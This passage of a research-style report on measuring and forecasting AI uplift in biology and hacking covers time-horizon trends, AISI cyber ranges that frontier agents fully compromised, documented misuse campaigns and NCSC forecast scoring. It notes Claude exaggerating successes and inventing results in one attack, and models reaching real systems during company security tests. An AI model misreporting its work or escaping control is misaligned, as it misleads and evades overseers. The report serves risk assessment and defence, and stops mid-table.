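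The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a narrow range given that the same panel's first median had been more than 20 points too high. If the true success rate were 7%, chance alone could easily put the result for a group of 77 anywhere between 1% and 13%. A repeat experiment of the same size would also probably fail to detect the modest improvement the panel expects by 2030, so it could produce another null result even if the forecast were right.

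The panel made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect newer models to help more. If wrong advice from the models held people back in 2025 and newer models no longer give it, 7% looks too low. The forecasters knew that AI had not helped but did not know why, so they may have overcorrected.

Other recent tests suggest that the improvement is real but incomplete. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which the researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

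*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests published in October, covers the planning side of DNA assembly, where AI had been of little help to the participants. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a complete and correct plan only 27% of the time. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but its plans tended to fail because of a single mistake that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check. Hong and colleagues had simplified the task in Active Site's trial, so the tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning* may be harder, and a model that fails many of them could still have helped the novices.

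Even with a correct plan, experiments go wrong and somebody has to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of this interpretation in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. Earlier tests mostly used charts and images that scientists had chosen for publication, which are much tidier than what a novice sees after a failed experiment.

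### Experts may have more to gain

GPT-6 Astra produced at least one correct plan for 36 of the 50 planning tasks (72%) in *BenchBench-Cloning* when it had ten attempts at each. A novice with ten plans has no good way to tell which one is right. An expert might pick it out, or repair a plan that contains one mistake. The same model could therefore be much more useful to a trained biologist than to a beginner, even though the biologist needs less help.

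Anthropic has compared experts with and without AI, but only on written work. In 2025, biologists with PhDs reportedly scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that the company described in 2026, scores were reportedly 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower ratio in this trial, 1.7, does not mean that the newer model helped less, because with a score of 0.37 without AI, even a perfect score with it would give a ratio of only 2.7. Reportedly, none of the plans in this trial was fully workable.

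These results show that AI can improve what experts write. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained even more on a computer, but the Active Site trial suggests that such gains may not carry over to the laboratory. However, experts already have the manual skills and can recognise bad advice, so what held novices back should hinder them less. Only a laboratory trial with experts could show whether AI helps them there too.

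Such a trial matters because Righetti estimates that people with PhDs account for most of the successful attempts expected without AI. A modest improvement in their abilities could therefore add to the risk sooner than a large improvement among people who even then couldn't finish the work.

Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run and wants researchers to begin piloting them now. Experts are difficult to recruit, and research that could contribute to a weapon needs closer supervision. Success is also harder to define. Most experts could complete Active Site's tasks without AI, and if 90% of them did, a 100% success rate with AI would be only 1.1 times as high. A useful trial would have to give experts an unfamiliar problem or measure how much time AI saves them. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how much faster or better experts would have to perform with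 AI for the result to count as dangerous.

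## How fast are AI agents improving at hacking?

Tests of hacking need no human volunteers, unlike the biology trials, so researchers can run them on almost every new model and track how quickly the results improve. On the most common measure, the best models' ability doubled about every five months from late 2024 to early 2026, and later models did better still.

### Measuring ability in human hours

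Researchers first collect tasks and find out how long a skilled person needs for each, by timing experts or asking them for estimates. A model then attempts every task, usually several times, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR developed this method for software engineering and uses 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique. METR's curve is logistic, and one can write it as

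p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H₅₀)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, H₅₀ is the horizon at 50% success, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of one hour. A horizon therefore means little unless the success rate comes with it. The critique treats the whole curve as a more complete summary than any single point on it.

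The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task would take a person, so an agent might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or need all day. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, stresses that a horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended".

If the horizon grows exponentially, its length after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of eight months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year. With 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold.

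### Eight months, then less than five

Those two doubling times come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how the institute got them. In each test task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. Human experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. The model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per task, which limits how long it can keep trying. Under these conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

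In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the second figure did not depend heavily on any one model.

Two models then beat both trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and managed the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task was rated at 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure where these models start to fail. It also could not tell whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had few human timings for those six tasks, so their difficulty is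 uncertain.

A second line of work began outside government in mid-2025, when Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five existing sets of hacking tasks. Peters found that the models' time horizon doubled about every five months, and that the best models of the time had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people six minutes. Peters later listed the study's weaknesses: each model tried each task only once, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the long tasks came from capture-the-flag contests.

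Peters later founded Lyptus Research, a small Australian nonprofit, which repeated the study in 2026 with better data. The new study used 291 tasks and had help from ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, the two best models had horizons of about three hours at 50% success. Both were above the study's trend lines, according to the summary in 4o4-ai's *import ai 452*.

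| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026, for models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

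The estimates for recent models are fairly close, which is reassuring given how differently the researchers chose their tasks. But the researchers all tested many of the same models, so a few unusual releases could skew every estimate. Rounding the doubling time also affects the implied growth rate. According to techUK's *government issues open letter to business leaders outlining ai cyber threats*, the UK government wrote to business leaders that capabilities were doubling every four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

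There is much less agreement about the length of the horizon. Peters measured six minutes in mid-2025, and Lyptus measured three hours for models released about seven months later. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, six minutes would have grown to only about 15 minutes in that time. Some of the difference is real progress, since the newest models were above the trend, but the change of method probably explains much of it. The starting level for extending the trend is therefore less certain than the growth rate.

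### From 16 minutes to 20 hours

Suppose someone in early 2026 had used AISI's figures to predict when a model would complete a hacking task that takes an expert 20 hours. The horizon would have to grow 75-fold from 16 minutes in September 2025, which is 6.2 doublings. At eight months per doubling, that would take 50 months, until late 2029. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take 29 months, until early 2028.

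AISI already had a task of about that length. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent must attack from start to finish. The agent has to complete 32 steps in nine stages to steal data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). This would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the task, and in May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That was 21 months before the earlier of the two predicted dates and three and a half years before the later one.

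The two measurements differ in three ways, so the horizon had not doubled every five weeks, even though comparing the results directly implies that it had.

One is the success rate. The 16-minute horizon requires 80% success, while 6 out of 10 is 60%. If β is 1 in the formula above, a model's task length at 60% success is 2.7 times its task length at 80%, which accounts for 1.4 of the 6.2 doublings.

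The token budget probably matters more. On the range, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the short tasks. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million lengthened its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If every further fivefold increase helped as much, a 40-fold increase would add about four doublings. Together the two corrections would explain 5.4 of the 6.2 doublings, and the remaining 0.8 would fit the old eight-month trend quite well.

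However, that correction is too large, because the ability to make use of 100 million tokens is part of what has improved. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from extra tokens, so an older model such as Sonnet 4.5 would have gained less from the bigger budget.

The tasks also differ in kind. The range's 20 hours are spread over 32 steps, an average of less than 40 minutes each, so it may be easier than a single puzzle that would take an expert 20 hours. But having to complete all the steps in order adds difficulty. If each step had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need a 98.4% chance at every step to have a 60% chance of finishing. Agents can retry, so they do not need to be that reliable on a first attempt, but they do need to notice their mistakes and recover from them.

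Comparing models only on AISI's short tasks is fairer because they all have the same token limit. The time horizon would have to double 4.9 times to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. It would have reached eight hours in about September 2027 at the faster rate and at the start of 2029 at the slower one. Mythos Preview was already completing all six tasks of eight hours or more in the spring of 2026. That is a small sample, but it puts the model well over a year ahead of the faster trend, with a higher success rate than the time horizon requires.

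A forecaster who relied on either version of AISI's curve would have expected the ability later than it arrived, and the version based on the longer history would have been further off. AISI did not make this forecast itself and had warned that the curve "is not a future prediction".

### The hardest range so far

Another limitation of short tasks is that each tests a skill in isolation. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. But a real intrusion requires an attacker to combine such skills across many machines, and AISI uses its ranges to test this.

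| Range | Kind of network | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended, with a planted route in | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none (December 2026) |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The main change from the earlier range, The Last Ones, is that the designers added stronger protections and no longer left a weakness on purpose for the agent to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).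 The protections include encrypted internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs.

AISI gave the agents a connection to the network but no login details, and told them only that their goal was to take control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and the other run ended early because of a technical fault. Both models formed theories about how the defences worked, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

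AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The surprise is understandable, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a couple of months before GPT-6 Astra, had failed every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

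The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. Completion rates on the range no longer distinguish the two Astra models, so the useful measures are now time and money. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost.

| Model | Median time | Median cost | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 | 11 of 11 |
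| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 | 12 of 12 |

Between the releases of GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the median attack became nearly three times as fast and cost 61% less. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures are the agents' running times, so they cannot go on the same chart as the time horizons, which are measured in expert hours.

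AI agents first completed a whole attack on a weakly defended simulated network in April 2026, and on a hardened one by November. According to Constantin, AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached its Critical level for hacking. This corroboration is useful because Irregular's earlier tests had left some doubt about how GPT-6 Astra would do against well-defended targets.

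### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy's network had automatic protection, but while the agents attacked it, no security team watched the alerts and no person or other AI responded to them. AISI had said in May that it was working on active defences for its tests, but its hardest range still lacked them in December. The results therefore do not show whether an agent could avoid detection or keep its access once somebody tried to remove it.

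This omission could change the result a great deal, because a slower attack gives defenders more time to notice it. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, a 42.6-hour attack would go unnoticed 11% of the time and a 15.4-hour attack 45% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on an unwatched network could therefore perform very differently if a security team were monitoring it. The true hourly chance might be much higher than 5%, since an agent that runs experiments on a network's defences is likely to set off alarms.

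Zorz lists several other features of the test, disclosed by AISI, that made the attack easier than it might be in practice. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked the latest updates, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help.

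The simulated company had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that build up in most organisations, which could have made it harder to attack than a real one. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now depend on, and this could have made it either easier or harder to attack. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results.

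Forecasts about criminals or lone attackers concern that human guide, but AISI did not measure how much the models would help such a person. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* came closer to measuring this. Researchers gave capture-the-flag tasks to novices and to people with technical backgrounds, and both groups found the harder tasks very difficult. Neither group could solve some of them even with the chatbots of 2025. RAND concluded that publicly available agents had since put such tasks within reach of anyone able to install one. It also noted that tests of attack alone miss any help AI gives defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses.

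In a blog post on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to KBY Technologies, it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. The NCSC expected such attacks to be detectable, but this helps only organisations that are looking for them and can respond in time.

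The NCSC's advice was mostly familiar. It told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet, replace equipment they cannot update or monitor, and use stronger logins. Its more demanding request was that they install security updates on exposed systems within hours, when days had been acceptable. It also said that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that it expected open-weight models to gain similar abilities during 2027.

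The NCSC's position seems about right. An unmonitored test network is a poor stand-in for a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks, so the lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for them.

### The hacking forecasts in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI advances from useful assistants to far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), gave numerical estimates of how good the best AI would be at hacking along the way. Two of the dates it forecast for have arrived or nearly arrived, which makes it one of the few detailed hacking forecasts that anyone can check.

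Dean used two measures, Cybench and the "hacking horizon". Cybench is a public set of 40 problems from professional capture-the-flag contests. The hacking horizon resembles AISI's time horizon but compares the AI with a team. An AI with a hacking horizon of one hour, for example, can do half of the hacking tasks that a top team of five could do in an hour. Both measures require the AI to cost no more than the people it replaces. The numbers are for the best model inside the leading American company, whether or not the public can use it.

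| Date | Cybench | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (starting estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 1.0 months |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 0.4 months |

The first Cybench forecast was very accurate. According to Peters, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a selection of the problems. The model did this in a single attempt, while Dean had allowed ten, so under Dean's rules the score would probably have been higher and the forecast a little too cautious. However, Irregular warns in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models may have seen public problems like these in their training data, which could have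 inflated the score.

The forecast of 100% by December 2026 has almost certainly come true. By September, OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises had become too easy for its models, and months before, Mythos Preview had completed all of the longest tasks in AISI's short suite.

Dean's horizon forecast is harder to score because nobody has timed teams of five. The nearest evidence for the end of 2025 is the Lyptus figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and may well have had in some form in December. Its horizon was 3.1 hours for a single expert. Five people who could share the work perfectly would finish the same tasks in 37 minutes. Dean also assumed that ordinary hacking takes about five times as long as contest problems suggest, because a real attacker follows several dead ends. That would cut the figure to seven minutes. With the larger token budget and neither correction,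 the horizon is 10.5 hours. Dean's 50 minutes is near the middle of this range on a log scale, so the forecast looks reasonable, but the range is too wide to test it strictly.

Dean's five-hour forecast for December 2026 was probably right too, and models may have reached that level early. The Last Ones involves 20 hours of expert work, so five experts would need four hours even if they divided it perfectly. Mythos Preview completed it in more than half of its attempts in May. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy would pay for perhaps an hour or two of one specialist's time, so the forecast's cost condition is met. But completing a few simulated networks is much less than completing half of all hacking tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved only 38% of Irregular's challenges, although these were chosen to be difficult.

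Dean's growth rate also deserves some credit. The forecast implied a doubling time of about five months through 2026. Seven months after it was published, AISI had much more data and estimated eight months, but AISI's February estimate was close to Dean's. Someone planning defences in late 2025 would have done better with Dean's forecast than with AISI's earlier estimate.

Dean's forecasts up to a horizon of five hours mainly extend the trend in test scores. For 2027, Dean instead assumed that AI would speed up AI research and that hacking ability would rise with it, so the forecast horizon grows 40,000-fold in a single year. At AISI's 4.7-month rate, it would grow from five hours to about 29 over that year. The first checkpoint is April 2027, when Dean expects a horizon of 24 hours and the 4.7-month trend gives nine. Testers will need new tasks to tell which forecast is closer, since the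 longest task in AISI's short suite would take one expert only 12 hours.

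## Are attackers already using AI agents, and did official forecasts foresee it?

Attackers were using AI agents against real organisations in September 2025, seven months before any model completed a whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks. They could do this because they do not need an agent that can complete an attack alone. They can try dozens of targets, accept failure at most of them and make the important decisions themselves.

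### A Chinese state campaign in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the company said its models had done 80–90% of the work. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

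People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Even if each hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of review, the highest ratio in these ranges, one person could supervise six break-ins at once.

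PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some security specialists doubted the 80–90% figure. Anthropic estimated it from the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, and could not see work the attackers did elsewhere. The figure is also the share of the work done by AI, which doesn't measure uplift because attackers have long used software to scan networks automatically.

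In this campaign, AI seems to have added speed and scale more than new ability. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security-testing tools, and its own software mainly connected them to Claude. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its reports. In August 2025 Anthropic already warned that AI was carrying out attacks as well as advising on them, and that it was making sophisticated cybercrime easier. But in the case Anthropic found that summer, people still directed the operation throughout.

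### Criminals and a lone activist in 2026

Within a year, Anthropic was finding people who worked the same way but had no apparent link to a state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, five of which involved large-scale hacking.

| Attackers | State or non-state | Targets and results | What the AI did |
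|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Non-state | Over a terabyte of data from one technology company, and data on about 200 customers of a software provider | Nearly all the work in the attack on the software provider |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Non-state | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the attacker sought $1.5–2.5 million, then attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Looked for weaknesses and exploited them, partly without supervision |
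| A French-speaking activist working alone | Non-state | 42 targets connected with European politics, with access gained to at least 14 | Worked in teams of agents at most stages, and wrote the activist's software |
| A group in Changsha, China, including two undergraduates | Unclear | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| A Russian espionage group | State-linked | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran much of the operation, while a person made each targeting decision |

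The Changsha group is hard to classify as a state or non-state actor. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage, and the group gathered the kind of material state intelligence services want, but Anthropic does not say that a government directed it. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The students could have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or building a portfolio.

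According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and deceptive emails and exploited systems without the latest updates, as attackers did before AI. The activist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites, and the Changsha group found several unknown flaws in a major security product, but these were all familiar kinds of weakness.

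Defenders had seen all of these kinds of attack before, but AI probably gave individuals a new ability to carry them out alone at this scale. Anthropic thinks campaigns of this size would previously have needed a team of skilled operators. The activist combined stolen records with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and built a search service to look up people connected with a political movement. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

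However, Anthropic had no comparison group, so it could not measure what the same people would have achieved without AI. The activist, for example, may already have been a good programmer. Anthropic's broader data suggest that some kind of skill still matters. It examined 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that "orchestration", the ability to organise agents to carry out a long operation, had replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk users.

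Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of the same accounts used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, used it to help move through a network after breaking in. The cases in the table are therefore unusual, and Anthropic says it chose them because they were the most notable.

People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had found and decided how to make money from it. In several of the worst break-ins, a person directed every step, so the agents' degree of autonomy is a poor guide to the damage.

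The attackers in these hacking operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to get hold of an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Attackers' results up to August 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what they could have done with the best models of the time.

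### The rise since September 2026

For most of 2026, these operations had no visible effect on the overall number of attacks. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking and defence within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued security updates at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

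Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving software that directs AI agents through an attack. Its makers had designed it for security teams that test their own defences, but attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others left the attacker with a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

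The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability". It still described the result as an uplift, because agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run. Thoroughness can matter because an organisation that left one old password exposed for years may have been safe only because no human attacker had time to look for it.

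In the United States, the FBI described a similar pattern in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a 5 December announcement warning of a broad shift towards "largely automated" attacks. It said that since at least October, attackers had targeted organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It did not name any victims or culprits. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and the FBI uses the term because an executive order tells it to, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). That same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

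The FBI had warned in November that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools. Martin writes that the same tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still picked the targets and supervised the attacks, and that, according to the November warning, malicious use of the tool had begun by August.

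The largest published numbers come from Japan, where companies report personal data breaches to a privacy regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the regulator's counts of unauthorised access, which are enough to calculate daily rates.

| Period | Reported incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
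| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and 15 times the previous year's average. The timing fits the British and American warnings, but the regulator's figures do not show which attacks used AI or who carried them out. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) says only that this is "believed". The rate was also already rising, having nearly doubled before September. And a single break-in at a supplier may produce many reports, because each company it serves may file its own.

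The Japanese figures are therefore strong evidence that attacks increased, but weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The NCSC's investigators attribute attacks to AI agents, but the NCSC has not published how many there were.

This record excludes a few well-known incidents from the summer of 2026 because they were failures to control AI, and nobody was using the models to commit a crime. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during the companies' own security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

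### What "unlikely" means in a British assessment

The NCSC published two forecasts of how attackers would use AI, in January 2024 and May 2025. Most of their claims use terms from the Probability Yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts share. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate probability range for each term. The last two columns of the table give the corresponding Brier scores, where lower is better.

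| Term | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.42–0.56 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 0.25–0.36 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.06–0.20 | 0.30–0.56 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.64–0.81 |
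| Almost certain | 95% or more | 0.00 | 0.90–1.00 |

"Unlikely" is a weaker word here than in ordinary speech. An analyst who calls ten events unlikely should expect about three of them to happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove bad judgment. "Realistic possibility" sounds like a faint chance but means nearly even odds. A forecast in those words can hardly score very well or very badly, because its Brier score will be close to the 0.25 of a coin toss whatever happens.

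Analysts express probabilities in words because they rarely have the data to justify an exact figure. They can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, to show how solid the evidence is and how easily the judgement might change. They might call an event "unlikely" with high confidence if they have years of good data, or with low confidence if the field changes every month. The NCSC's two published assessments give no confidence ratings, but the 2025 one warns that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, that means a 55–75% chance of something important happening that the analysts did not foresee.

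### Scoring the January 2024 assessment

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered the two years to January 2026, though some of its claims ran only to 2025. In the tables below, a claim is "borne out" if events matched it and "overtaken" if events went against it, even after its deadline. It is "undecided" if the public evidence doesn't settle it. Only real attacks count as evidence, except for the assumption about progress in AI itself.

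| Claim | Stated chance | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Borne out | Officials reported this by late 2024, though without figures |
| Attackers will analyse stolen data faster | Almost certain | Borne out | Claude sorted stolen data for the Chinese group in 2025 |
| The threat will come from better versions of existing techniques | None given | Borne out | This was still true in late 2026 |
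| More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out | The first well-documented case dates from September 2025 |
| Only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources will manage sophisticated uses | Highly likely | Overtaken | Attackers needed only commercial models and ordinary tools |
| Better access for novices will add to ransomware | Likely | Undecided | No public count separates out AI's contribution |
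| Less-skilled attackers will get no help in moving through a network | None given | Overtaken | Agents were doing this for opportunistic criminals in 2026 |
| No significant breakthrough in AI will occur | Assumption | Overtaken | Models became far better at finding flaws in 2026 |

The first claim was easy to get right. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, so the agency was in effect judging its own forecast. In January 2024 it had also written that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. By that reasoning, any rise in attacks would confirm the forecast, even if AI had not contributed to it.

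The NCSC's claim about stolen data was better because it described a mechanism that investigators could look for. In the Chinese campaign, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of one victim's database, and a person then needed 5 to 20 minutes to review the results. Anthropic detected this within the two years that the NCSC's forecast covered.

On the public evidence, the NCSC was also right that more advanced uses would probably not arrive before 2025. But its forecast covered only 11 months and did not define "advanced" exactly. A state could also have used AI in a sophisticated attack in 2024 without anyone finding out. The first documented campaign came less than nine months after the forecast period ended, so the same forecast extended by a year would have been wrong.

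The NCSC's reasoning about who would benefit held up less well. It thought sophisticated attacks would require good data for training an AI model and expertise in both AI and hacking. The Chinese group did have ample resources, as the NCSC expected, but it used a model anyone could pay for and tools anyone could download. By the spring of 2026 a lone activist was running agents against dozens of organisations. The NCSC had partly allowed for this, calling it a "realistic possibility" (a 40–50% chance) that these requirements would matter less as better models spread.

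The forecast for novices is harder to judge. In January 2024 the NCSC put opportunistic criminals in its least-skilled group and expected AI not to help them move from one machine to another inside a network. The ShinyHunters affiliates whom Anthropic describes as opportunists used agents to do this, but some of them may have been more skilled than the NCSC's category implies.

In 2024, the NCSC assumed that there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI" over the next two years. It gave the example of artificial general intelligence, or AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and nothing so dramatic had arrived by January 2026. Three months later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. This was a demonstration of ability, not an attack, but the NCSC was right that a breakthrough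 could have significant implications for finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

### Scoring the May 2025 assessment

By May 2025 the NCSC had more evidence and made more specific claims. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* covers the period "to 2027", which could mean the start of that year, in which case the period is almost over, or the end, which would leave another year for the undecided claims to be settled.

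| Claim | Stated chance | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
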